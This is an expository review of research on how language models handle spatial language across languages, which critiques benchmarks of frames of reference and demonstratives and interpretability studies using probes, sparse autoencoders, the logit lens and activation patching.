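| Intrinsic (the object's own sides) | 50.9 | 52.0 | 54.0 |

GPT-4o's answers fitted the English convention best in all three languages and in nearly all the others. The exceptions were a few languages, such as Konkani and Amharic, where its answers were close to random.

This part of the test used cars and other objects that have fronts. The conventions matter most for objects without fronts, since a Hausa speaker could describe a car by its own sides. Repeating the test with the two balls would allow a fairer comparison with Hausa and Tamil speakers.

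### Pooling or conditioning on language

To see what a language average would predict, suppose 90% of a model's training text is English and 10% is Hausa, and speakers of each language always follow their usual convention. The model must classify the near side of a ball as its front or not.

A model that pools the two languages gives "front" a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, whichever language the question is in. A model that conditions on the language gives it a probability of 1 in English and 0 in Hausa. GPT-4o tends to use the English convention in Hausa, which resembles the pooled model's behavior.

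The preference was weaker in Hausa, where the error for the translated convention was 12.0 points higher than for the reflected one, compared with 17.9 points higher in English. GPT-4o may have partly learned the Hausa convention, but the difference was about as small in Hindi (11.3) and Sesotho (12.6), so it may instead perform less consistently in some languages.

Machine-translated training data could also explain the result, without any pooling. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often train multilingual vision-language models on machine-translated captions. Suppose 80% of the Hausa captions in the example are translations from English that keep the English convention. A model that conditions perfectly on the language would then give "front" a probability of 0.8 in Hausa. The test could not easily distinguish this from the pooled model's 0.9.

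The translated questions have a similar problem. A translator may use a Hausa phrase that corresponds to *in front of* in a dictionary but sounds like a translation, and the model may respond with English conventions. Questions written by Hausa speakers would solve this problem, but not the problem with the training data. Solving that would require training a model on captions that Hausa speakers wrote.

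People can also carry a convention from one language into another. In 2014, Jürgen Bohnemeyer and colleagues found that speakers of Indigenous languages who were more proficient in Spanish used its usual convention, the reflected one, more often in their native language. A bilingual person can therefore know two languages, each with its own words and grammar, and still make the same kind of error as GPT-4o.

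### *This* and *that*

Demonstratives such as *this* and *that* also depend on a viewpoint. If two people face each other across a table, each usually means a different cup by *this cup*. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) tests whether people and language models interpret these words in the same way in English and in Chinese, where the words are *zhè* ("this") and *nà* ("that").

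In one of the five scenes, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit. The respondent plays Ava, who says, "Eat that plate of fruit." Respondents were asked which fruit is left after someone has eaten that plate. They could select one or more answers from the fruit near Ava, the fruit near Irie, the fruit in the middle and "all of the above". If *that plate* means the one near Irie, the fruit near Ava and the fruit in the middle should be left.

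The study collected 6,400 answers from 320 people, 160 native speakers of each language. The main comparison, which used only *this* and *that*, had just 40 people per language because most participants answered versions that included words such as *my* and *your*. The models answered each question ten times.

The table shows how often people and models gave the expected answer, in which the speaker's *this* refers to the nearest plate and *that* to the farthest. It also counts answers that left out the middle plate but were otherwise as expected.

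| Respondents | You say *this* | You say *that* | The other person says *this* | The other person says *that* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 76.5% | 81.5% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| Chinese speakers | 85.0% | 52.5% | 86.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.1, English | 80% | 54% | 70% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, Chinese | 80% | 38% | 72% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, English | 48% | 38% | 62% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Chinese | 54% | 20% | 0% | 12% |
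| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | 64% | 58% | 40% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Chinese | 68% | 62% | 40% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, English | 38% | 0% | 10% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Chinese | 18% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Qwen3 Max, English | 20% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Max, Chinese | 24% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

English speakers distinguished *this* from *that* fairly consistently when they were speaking, but about a third of them kept their own viewpoint when the other person spoke. Chinese speakers switched viewpoints easily for *zhè* but divided almost evenly over which plate *nà* meant. These differences may partly reflect who took part, because the researchers recruited the two groups through different online platforms.

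Wang and colleagues conclude that the models answer similarly in both languages and tend to reason as English speakers do. Gemini's results fit this description, since its scores in the two languages differed by no more than six points and were higher in both when the respondent was speaking than when the other person was.

The other models fit it less well. GPT-5.1 did better with *this* than with *that* in both languages, which is more like the Chinese speakers' pattern. Claude's answers differed greatly between languages, though not in the way people's did. When the other person said *zhè*, Claude never gave the expected answer, and it said only the plate near the other person was left in 60% of cases. This would make sense if Claude took *zhè* to mean the plate nearest the respondent, whoever was speaking. Chinese speakers rarely made this mistake.

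The models may also have scored poorly because they misunderstood the puzzle, even if they interpret *this* and *that* correctly. They often chose "all of the above", which people almost never did. Qwen chose it in 76% to 84% of its answers in English. That option is wrong whatever *this* means, because someone has eaten the food on one of the three plates.

Adding a pronoun helps separate these explanations. When the English question used a phrase such as *that plate of yours*, Claude chose the two expected plates in 80% of cases where the respondent was speaking, compared with 34% for *that* alone. The puzzle was otherwise the same, so at least some of Claude's difficulty comes from the demonstrative. However, the models still often chose "all of the above" when the question included a pronoun.

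### Viewpoint questions in eight languages

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle changes of viewpoint in text alone. Its benchmark, MentalMap, describes 100 simulated homes in eight languages. The questions cover where an object is, how the scene looks from another position, what has changed after someone moves things, and which objects are in which containers. Professional translators produced the non-English versions, and native speakers checked them.

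All but the smallest of the 13 models scored sharply lower on the viewpoint questions. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered about 89% of the simplest questions correctly but only about a quarter of the viewpoint questions. No model averaged more than 30% on viewpoint across the eight languages. The table shows GPT-4o's scores, people's scores on the questions about changes to the scene, and the frame of reference the researchers assigned to each language.

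| Language | Assigned frame | GPT-4o, viewpoint | GPT-4o, changes to the scene | People, changes to the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Relative | 32.4% | 52.4% | 42.3% |
| German | Relative | 24.8% | 35.9% | 43.5% |
| Spanish | Relative | 23.3% | 39.2% | 38.6% |
| Chinese | Intrinsic | 30.9% | 44.3% | 41.7% |
| Japanese | Intrinsic | 24.2% | 40.5% | 45.2% |
| Korean | Intrinsic | 36.3% | 40.8% | 44.6% |
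| Arabic | Absolute | 36.0% | 29.8% | 37.6% |
| Thai | Mixed | 26.3% | 37.8% | 35.4% |

GPT-4o did better on viewpoint questions in Korean and Arabic than in English, although it did best in English on questions about changes to the scene. A preference for English conventions therefore cannot explain all of its difficulty with viewpoint. These questions test spatial operations rather than primitives such as containment.

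The prompt also affects the scores. When Pan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to reason step by step, its viewpoint score in English rose from 10.2% to 42.7%. The same instruction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 15.6 points.

People found the viewpoint questions even harder. In a pilot study with at least three native speakers of each of the eight languages, they scored zero in every language. They had to work from the text alone, without taking notes, and any question they skipped counted as wrong. Pan and colleagues suggest that both people and models run out of working memory when they have to imagine a scene from text.

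This explanation is more convincing for people than for models, because a model can use the whole description at every step and does not have to remember it as a person does. A score of zero in every language also cannot show whether speakers of different languages find these questions equally hard, because no group could score any lower. Easier questions, or the same questions with pencil and paper allowed, would be more informative.

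### Frames, scripts and training data

Most languages offer more than one frame of reference. English speakers, for example, often use an intrinsic frame for cars and an absolute one for cities. Speakers of the same language can also differ in which frame they use. Eric Pederson found that rural Tamil speakers used fixed bearings where urban speakers used left and right, so it is risky to judge a model's Tamil by a single convention, as COMFORT does.

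GPT-4o's scores do not correspond closely to the assigned frames either. Its viewpoint scores in the three "relative" languages range from 23.3% to 32.4%, and those in the three "intrinsic" languages from 24.2% to 36.3%. MentalMap includes relative, absolute and intrinsic descriptions in every language, so a better comparison would be how a model's accuracy with each type of description varies across languages.

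Pan and colleagues also grouped the languages by how well nine models performed in each. The analysis produced three groups: English, German and Spanish; Chinese, Japanese and Korean; and Arabic and Thai. Pan and colleagues see this as a grouping by script and suggest that the amount of training text in each script explains it.

However, the first two groups also match the languages they had assigned relative and intrinsic frames, so frames of reference could explain those groups equally well. Only the pairing of Arabic with Thai, which they had assigned different frames, favours the explanation based on training data. The scores used for the grouping also included the questions about changes and containers, most of which do not depend on a frame of reference. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare languages that share a script but prefer different frames, such as Tzeltal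 and Spanish, which both use the Latin alphabet.

A model can also perform differently in two languages that use the same frame. *MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) tested eight models on identical mazes in English and Icelandic. At each step, the model received its coordinates, the position of the exit and the distance to the nearest wall in each direction, then chose to move north, south, east or west. The Icelandic version used the corresponding words, such as *norður* for "north".

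There were five mazes of each size. The largest that Claude Opus 4 could solve was 11 × 11 in English and 8 × 8 in Icelandic. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same results, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 12 × 12 in English and 8 × 8 in Icelandic. The overall advantage for English was statistically significant, but after Einarsson corrected for testing eight models, the differences for individual models were not significant. OpenAI's o3 solved every maze up to 15 × 15 in both languages. In a further test, it solved a 30 × 30 maze but failed a 40 × 40 maze in both languages.

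Einarsson suggests that models' spatial reasoning comes from patterns in language rather than from a mechanism that works in any language. The results for o3 are hard to reconcile with this as a claim about all models. The weaker models might also use the same mechanism in both languages but misread Icelandic instructions more often, which would produce the same gap. Researchers could check this by giving a model Icelandic instructions with arrows in place of the four direction words. If the gap remained, the direction words could not be its only cause.

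## Spatial features in English, Chinese and Arabic

A model can get similar scores in two languages whether it uses the same mechanism for both or a different one for each, so scores alone are not enough to tell which it does. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, Jiyuan An, Liner Yang and colleagues therefore examined the internals of small open models as they solved spatial problems in English, Chinese and Arabic. The "computational primitives" in the paper's title are spatial operations, such as combining relations, so the study does not test containment, support or fit.

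### Three kinds of problem

The study has three families of multiple-choice questions, each with four options.

In the first family, the model reads 3 to 10 spatial relations between lettered objects and has to combine them to work out where the last object is relative to the first. For example, if B is left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C and E is right of D, then E is directly behind A, because the left and right steps cancel out.

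The second family involves tracking orientation. Someone who faces north, then turns right, left, around and right again ends up facing west.

In the third, the model starts at the point (0, 0, 0) and follows instructions to move, rotate, reflect and change scale. The paper's example seems to be faulty. The model moves 3 units forward and 2 to the right, reflects its position across the vertical axis, and moves up 1. Reflecting across the vertical axis reverses the signs of the other two coordinates, which gives (−2, −3, 1), but this is not one of the options. The intended answer is probably (2, 3, 1), which comes from reversing only the sign of the height. If other questions have the same fault, the movement scores partly measure whether a model guesses this convention.

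An and colleagues wrote the questions separately in each language instead of translating them. They report results for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. The models had to answer with a single token, without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict the correct position of the last object relative to the first, the correct final direction as (cos θ, sin θ), or the correct final coordinates. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, using the best layer for each probe.

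| Task | Measure | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining relations | Correct answers | 49.0% | 47.5% | 31.0% |
| | Probe R² | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Tracking orientation | Correct answers | 28.0% | 28.0% | 26.0% |
| | Probe R² | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Following movements | Correct answers | 62.0% | 52.5% | 57.5% |
| | Probe R² | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Guessing would give 25%, so the model was probably guessing on orientation. The probes for the other two tasks found some information, but not much. An R² of 0.40 means the typical error is only about 23% smaller than it would be from always predicting the average, because √(1 − 0.40) is about 0.77.

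Better probe results did not mean better answers. For movement, the probe did best in Chinese, where the model answered the fewest questions correctly.

### Checking the figures

Some of the reported figures conflict. The paper's table gives the movement probe in English a peak R² of 0.40 at layer 20, but the text gives about 0.25 around layer 16. The discussion also uses 0.40, so the lower figure may come from an earlier version. The table also lists layer 31 as the best layer for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has only 28 layers. The base model's movement results in Chinese and Arabic are identical in every digit, which suggests a copying error.

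The gap between the best and worst language was smallest on the orientation task, where all the scores were close to chance, although An and colleagues conclude that performance varies least between languages on the movement task. The instruction-tuned Qwen model had a gap of 9.5 points for movement and 18 for relations, but the base model had a gap of 11 for movement and 10.5 for relations. With 200 questions per test, a difference of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance.

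Llama answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly in every task and language, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Yet its probes in English did about as well as Qwen's, with an R² of 0.38 for relations and 0.39 for movement. Llama probably often responded with something other than one of the four letters, such as a space or the start of a sentence. If so, its scores are weak evidence of whether it can use spatial information. Comparing only the probabilities it gave to the four letters would be fairer.

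### How far counting words could go

The probe for relations might succeed even if the model represents no spatial layout. A program writes each question by placing every new object relative to an earlier one chosen at random, so usually only some of the facts connect the last object to the first. A probe could ignore these connections and count words, placing the last object further right the more often *right* occurs compared with *left*.

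We can estimate how well this would work. Suppose the program makes each choice with equal probability, apart from its rule that the last object is never placed directly relative to the first. Each fact then adds an independent step in a random direction. The steps on the path from the first object to the last determine the answer, and the others add noise to the count. The expected R² is therefore the average number of facts on the path divided by the average number in the question:

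R² = 2.76 / 6.5 ≈ 0.42

This is slightly better than the real probes, which reached 0.37 for Qwen and 0.38 for Llama. Counting words would not work for orientation, because the result of turning right depends on which way the person was facing. So word counts could explain why the probes succeeded on relations but found nothing for orientation.

For movement, a probe could similarly add up the distances in each direction, although reflections and rotations would make this less accurate. An and colleagues do not report checking for this shortcut with a control task or an untrained model.

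They also trained a separate probe for each language, so their results, unlike the polar probe's, cannot show whether languages share a spatial direction.

### Features for different tasks and languages

An and colleagues next trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen's activations. About 3% to 5% of the features were selective for something spatial, such as a compass direction or a range of coordinates. Only 12% to 18% of the features overlapped between task families, so the researchers conclude that the model uses mostly separate features for different spatial tasks.

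However, two autoencoders can find different features even in the same activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features each and were trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in one had a close match in the other.

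The Qwen study appears to use a separate autoencoder for each combination of task and language, and the paper does not explain how the researchers matched features across autoencoders. We therefore cannot tell how much of the difference between tasks comes from the model.

The 30% is not a direct baseline because it came from a different type of autoencoder than the one used on Qwen, and Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with Qwen's type. But they also found less agreement when autoencoders were larger or had less training. The Qwen autoencoders had 114,688 features and were trained on at most about 420,000 tokens, fewer than four per feature. Their learning rate was set to rise over the first 1,000 steps, but training lasted only 300 to 400. Training two autoencoders on the same task and language from different random starts would show how much overlap to expect when the model's features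 are identical.

When An and colleagues ranked features by how often they were active, the languages shared some of them, but they shared far fewer when the ranking was by estimated importance to the result. The paper gives no percentages. They conclude that the model uses different internal pathways in different languages to get similar results.

Each feature's importance score is its activation multiplied by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the result is to a small change in that feature. The score estimates the effect of changing the feature without changing it. Ranking features by these scores can also exaggerate small differences. If two features have almost the same function, one might rank just above the cut-off in English and the other just above it in Arabic. The overlap would then look low even though the model had both features in both languages.

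### What the interventions changed

To test whether activations affect answers about movement, the researchers changed one instruction, for example from "move left" to "move right", and patched activations from the altered question into the original. This shifted Qwen's answers towards the altered route, most strongly at layers 14 to 18. These layers therefore carry information that affects the answer. But patching a whole activation transfers everything that differs between the two questions, including the word *right*, so it does not isolate a representation of position.

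Patching the final layers had little effect, which An and colleagues see as evidence that the spatial information fades before the model answers. A simpler explanation is that they patched earlier tokens, which can no longer influence the answer by the final layer. A model computes its next word from the final activation of the last token, so replacing that activation with the one from the altered question would have reproduced the altered answer exactly.

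They also removed the most important spatial features and report that accuracy fell by 29% on orientation and 14.5% on movement, while removing other features had little effect. The 29% cannot be in percentage points, because orientation accuracy was only 28% to begin with. If it is relative, accuracy fell from 28% to about 20%, and both scores are near chance. The two figures could also be the same result in different units, since 14.5% of 200 questions is 29 questions.

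The study's safest conclusion is about orientation, where Qwen did no better than guessing in any of the three languages and a linear probe could not read the final direction from its activations. The patching results suggest that the middle layers carry information from the movement instructions to the answer. The claims that the model uses separate features for each task and separate pathways for each language need better controls. So the study gives little reason to prefer common components, a language average or separate mechanisms, even for spatial operations.

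### Opposites in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) reports clearer evidence of shared features in a simpler task. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers used features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder and traced how the features influenced one another and the answer.

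They describe the computation as having three parts: the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to ("small") and the language of the answer. They then replaced each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model produced a synonym in the right language, even though the replacement features came from an English sentence. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer.

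These results are hard to explain if the model has entirely separate mechanisms for each language. But swapping in the synonym features worked consistently only when the researchers made them about four times as strong as they had been in the original sentence. Changes that large could have effects that don't occur in the model's normal computation.

In Claude, too, the three languages shared fewer influential features than active ones. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were among the important influences on the answer in all three. This pattern is similar to the one An and colleagues reported, but swapping features between languages works in Claude, so a low overlap in influential features is compatible with a shared mechanism.

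To test more broadly whether languages share features, the researchers compared paragraphs with their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

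In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that the feature overlap between English and French also increases with the length of the text. The last sentences of matching paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did, but the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs shared fewer. Jermyn and Gurnee think the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text. Short spatial questions might therefore reveal less sharing than longer descriptions of the same scenes.

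In a similar result for grammar, *The Same but Different* reports evidence that models use the same circuit for English and Chinese where the two languages use the same grammatical process.

### Whether models work in English

A shared mechanism could still be an English one. A model might translate a Chinese question into something like English, work out the answer and translate it back. Chris Wendler and colleagues tested this idea on Llama 2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation **h** from an earlier layer:

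p = softmax(W**h**)

W is the matrix that normally converts the last layer's activation into a score for each token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Applying both to an earlier layer's activation shows roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

When Llama 2 completed a task in a language other than English, the English version of the answer often became likely in the middle layers before the version in the target language did. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, rather than literally translating into English first.

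Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found a similar pattern for words that carry a lot of meaning in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences. They also found that steering worked better with directions computed from English text than from text in the language the model was using. This evidence is stronger because it includes the model's behaviour as well as logit lens results.

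The language that dominates a model's middle layers depends on the training text. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) found English in Llama 2's middle layers, but both English and Japanese in those of Swallow, a model with additional Japanese training. In LLM-jp, which was trained on equal amounts of the two languages, the middle layers favoured Japanese when the answer had to be in Chinese, and English when it had to be in French. An average of how people talk about space would also shift with the training text, but these results concern which words a model is about to produce. They do not show whether it groups scenes as speakers of one language do.

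The logit lens may also exaggerate the role of English. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared it with a method that groups activations by language and checks which group a new activation most resembles. They tested up to 12 models and 27 languages. The grouping method generally found less English in the same activations. In Apertus-8B, a model with more balanced multilingual abilities, activations that did not resemble the prompt's language nearly always resembled a language other than English. Neither method shows which language the model "really" uses, and Bayazit and colleagues did not test either with interventions.

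### English as the default output

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used patching to separate the language of a model's output from its content. They chose passages that a model translated well for one language pair but badly for another, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the last token's activation from the successful attempt into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time. As controls, they used an activation from a different passage and the average over many passages.

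In Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, patching at layer 16 switched most of the output to English. The controls worked just as well, so the patch at this layer supplied a language but not the content of a particular passage. From layer 17, the activation from the matching passage worked better than the controls. On a reading test, patching in the activation from a successful attempt at the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. An activation from a different question gave about 26%. The choice between closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, appeared only around layer 24.

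Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, though the stages were less distinct in Llama. English therefore seems to be the default output language at the position they tested, but the content is not necessarily in English.

Their results also show a limit of sparse autoencoders. In the cases they compared, replacing Gemma's whole activation or adding an average difference between activations put 76% to 97% of the output into English. Changing the features that the autoencoder associated with each language left the figure between 0% and 5%, the same as before the change. A mechanism can therefore have a large effect without appearing in the features a researcher selects, which is another reason not to infer separate mechanisms in Qwen from low overlap between important features.

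### Shared features with English categories

Even if a feature is active in every language, it may still follow the categories of one. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues use a measure of sharing that illustrates the problem. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), they calculate

H = −Σ p<sub>l</sub> log p<sub>l</sub>

where p<sub>l</sub> is the share of a feature's activity that comes from language *l*. They rescale the result so that a feature active in only one language scores 0 and a feature equally active in all of them scores 1.

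A sharing score shows whether a feature is active in both languages, but not which language's categories it follows. Suppose a model has a feature that responds to a cassette in its case and an apple in a bowl, but not to a ring on a finger. If it responds this way equally often in English and Korean text, it gets the highest possible score, even though it groups the scenes as English *in* does and not as Korean *kkita* does.

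A model could develop such features because most of its training text is in English. A feature that helps predict *in* often reduces the model's errors, while one that helps choose between *kkita* and *nehta* is useful only in the much smaller amount of Korean text. The model could reuse the feature it learned from English for Korean sentences, then use the nouns to choose the right verb in later layers. Its Korean would usually be correct even though the shared feature followed English usage. This is a realistic concern for the models in the spatial study, since *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) describes Qwen 2.5 as trained mainly in English.

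Asking for the opposite of "small" cannot reveal this problem, because English, French and Chinese speakers would all answer with a word for "large" or "big". The Anthropic researchers did find a bias towards English at the output stage. Claude's shared features for largeness had stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages, which depended more on features specific to each language. But a model could have this output bias and still have neutral categories, or the reverse.

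English features may also be hard to distinguish from general ones. *LangFIR* (2026) reports that removing the two features most specific to a language from Llama 3.1 8B made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had little effect on others. Removing the English features, however, changed almost nothing at most layers. One possible reason is that the model spreads information about English across many features that it also uses for general concepts.

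But models can share features across languages without training on English. Harrasse and colleagues trained small models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and another model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers were the most widely shared, whatever the mix of languages. They conclude that this sharing is a property of the architecture. But all of the text came from human languages, so the content of the shared features could still be inherited from those languages.

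Tokenization may also contribute to differences between languages. In their models, the tokenizer often split Arabic words into small pieces, even though it was trained on equal amounts of each language, and the first few layers had to put the words back together. This could explain some of Qwen's difficulty with relations in Arabic, even if it represents space the same way in each language.

Harrasse and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could test whether the shared features reflect English categories. They could take scenes that English speakers group together but Arabic or Chinese speakers separate, describe them in Arabic or Chinese, and compare the model trained on 90% English with the one trained on no English. If the descriptions activate the same shared feature only in the mostly English model, the English text probably shaped that feature.

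## What the answer changes for reading a model's internals

Suppose a researcher gives an open model English prompts about apples in bowls and cups on tables, finds a direction in its activations that separates the two kinds of scene, and labels it "containment". The same model controls a warehouse robot whose operators write to it in Korean. A colleague uses the direction in an alarm meant to go off whenever the model plans to put something inside a closed container. Whether the alarm works depends on what the direction represents.

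| If the model has | The direction represents | Check | Error if the researcher skips the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common components | The relation itself | Test it on other languages, metaphors and tasks | Giving a broad label to a direction for one word or topic |
| One language average | A convention, mostly an English one | Test it on scenes where English wording and the physical arrangement differ | Predicting physical events from how English speakers talk |
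| Separate mechanisms | Containment in English text only | Test it on Korean text, next to a probe trained in Korean | Trusting an alarm that cannot detect anything in Korean |

If the model represents containment as a common component, the direction for it should work in Korean and outside kitchen contexts. Johnson's theory traces phrases such as *in trouble* to the CONTAINER schema, so the direction should also respond to metaphors. The test phrases should avoid the word *in*, as *the news leaked* does. The direction should also affect the model's predictions in other tasks, such as whether coins will fall out of a purse. The label transfers equally well if the model inherited the component from human languages, as long as people wrote the text it reads.

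English speakers say passengers are *on* a bus, although they are inside it, and a crack is *in* a cup, although the cup does not hold it. If the direction is a language average that groups the passengers with cups on tables and the crack with apples in bowls, "what English speakers call *in*" would be a more accurate label. The alarm might still work for many Korean plans, but it would make systematic errors where English and Korean group scenes differently.

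Suppose the model uses separate mechanisms for English and Korean, and the alarm catches 95% of the relevant plans in English and goes off by mistake for 5% of the others. If the direction carries no information in Korean, the alarm might go off for about 5% of all Korean plans. It would then catch only about 5 of 100 plans to put something in a closed container, and the small number of alarms would look reassuring. If Korean activations are also shifted along the direction, the alarm might go off constantly or never.

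These errors follow from the hypotheses and are not experimental findings. The polar probe kept working in French, Spanish and Italian, which is encouraging, but those languages express left and above much as English does. A label should include the language of the examples behind it until someone tests that label in another language. Diera and Scherp took all their word pairs from WordNet, a database of English, so their features for relations between words may hold only for English.

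### Decodable, used and generative structure

A researcher also needs to know what the model does with the direction. In their criteria for world models, Li and colleagues divide a network into two steps. The function f<sub>1</sub> turns the input into activations, and f<sub>2</sub> turns the activations into the output. The activations contain a world model if

g(f<sub>1</sub>(α(w))) = φ<sub>1</sub>(w)

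For the containment direction, the symbols mean the following:

- **w** is the state of the world, such as a kitchen with an apple in a bowl.
- **α** is the process by which someone describes the kitchen in text.
- **g** is a simple function, such as a linear probe.
- **φ<sub>1</sub>** gives the correct answer, "contained" or "not contained".

The equation only has to hold approximately. It makes containment decodable, but the model may not use it. For a causal world model, the probe's reading must also predict some aspect of the output:

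h(f<sub>2</sub>(z)) = φ<sub>2</sub>(g(z))

Here z is the activation, and h picks out the aspect of interest, such as whether the next word is *in* or *on*. φ<sub>2</sub> predicts that aspect from the reading alone. If the researcher changes the reading, the word should change as φ<sub>2</sub> predicts.

Li and colleagues also define local world models, which hold only for some inputs, and speculate that these are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. A direction that represents containment only in English text could be part of such a model.

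*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports a gap between the information that probes can decode from a language model and the information the model uses. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a reasoning question correctly, then applied each probe to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%. Removing the directions that the probes relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the test. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share this information but hardly use it. However, the probes beat the baseline by only about three points, so they had barely found the information, and removing those directions is a weak test of whether the models use it.

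Even a causal world model may not help a network predict what happens next. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, so a direction could meet their criteria by controlling the choice between *in* and *on*, even if the model cannot predict that tipping the bowl will spill the apples. We can call structure that supports such predictions generative. To test for it, a researcher could change the reading for the apples from "in the bowl" to "not in the bowl", then ask the model where they are after someone carries the bowl to another room. If the structure is generative, the model should answer that the apples stayed behind.

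The warehouse alarm only requires that a probe can decode containment, provided the probe is reliable in Korean. Steering the robot with the same activation direction would require evidence that the model uses that direction. Predicting what the model will do in unfamiliar situations would require evidence of generative structure.

### Whether a feature belongs to the model

If the researcher found the containment direction with a sparse autoencoder, the direction may partly reflect that autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders by matching their features one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 for both the weights that detect it and the weights that write it back into the activation.

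By this measure, two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, more than the larger Llama 3 8B autoencoders did. Even with nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret, so a clear meaning does not guarantee that a feature will appear in another autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose therefore treat the features as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

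In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The average feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another autoencoder. That rate is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because these autoencoders were smaller.

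Removing the unstable features made the reconstructed activations only slightly worse, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. More training reduced the unstable share to about 8%.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same part of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in a small artificial example with 80 features pointing in all directions and 20 confined to a plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

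If containment and support shared such a plane, different autoencoders could divide it along different axes, as in the earlier example of rotated axes. The plane would then be a property of the model, and "containment" would be only one way of describing part of it. The researcher should therefore train several autoencoders and check whether the containment feature reappears. If it does not, the researcher should check whether the autoencoders still recover the same plane.

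A plausible label for a feature cannot replace this check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatically written explanations of the features could still score highly.

A feature can reappear in every autoencoder trained on the same model without being a spatial primitive. It could represent what English speakers call *in*, for example. Finding the same structure in separately trained models would be more informative.

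### The claim that models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained separately, with different objectives and kinds of data, increasingly represent things in the same way and are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, text and images are the shadows, and the models gradually recover the reality behind them.

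Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different models might learn similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image and its caption, they found the ten other images that the vision model represents most similarly to the image, and the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to the caption. If three of those ten images have their captions among the ten captions, the score is 3/10. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all pairs. It was higher for more capable language models but reached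 only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether this is strong agreement.

They also propose a possible endpoint. In an idealised world, a model that learns which observations occur together will represent the similarity of *a* and *b*, apart from a constant, as

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

K compares how often *a* and *b* occur together with how often they would by chance. If spoons occur with cups four times as often as chance predicts, K is log 4. When a model learns from text, *a* and *b* are words, so a model that averages how people talk about space could reach the same endpoint.

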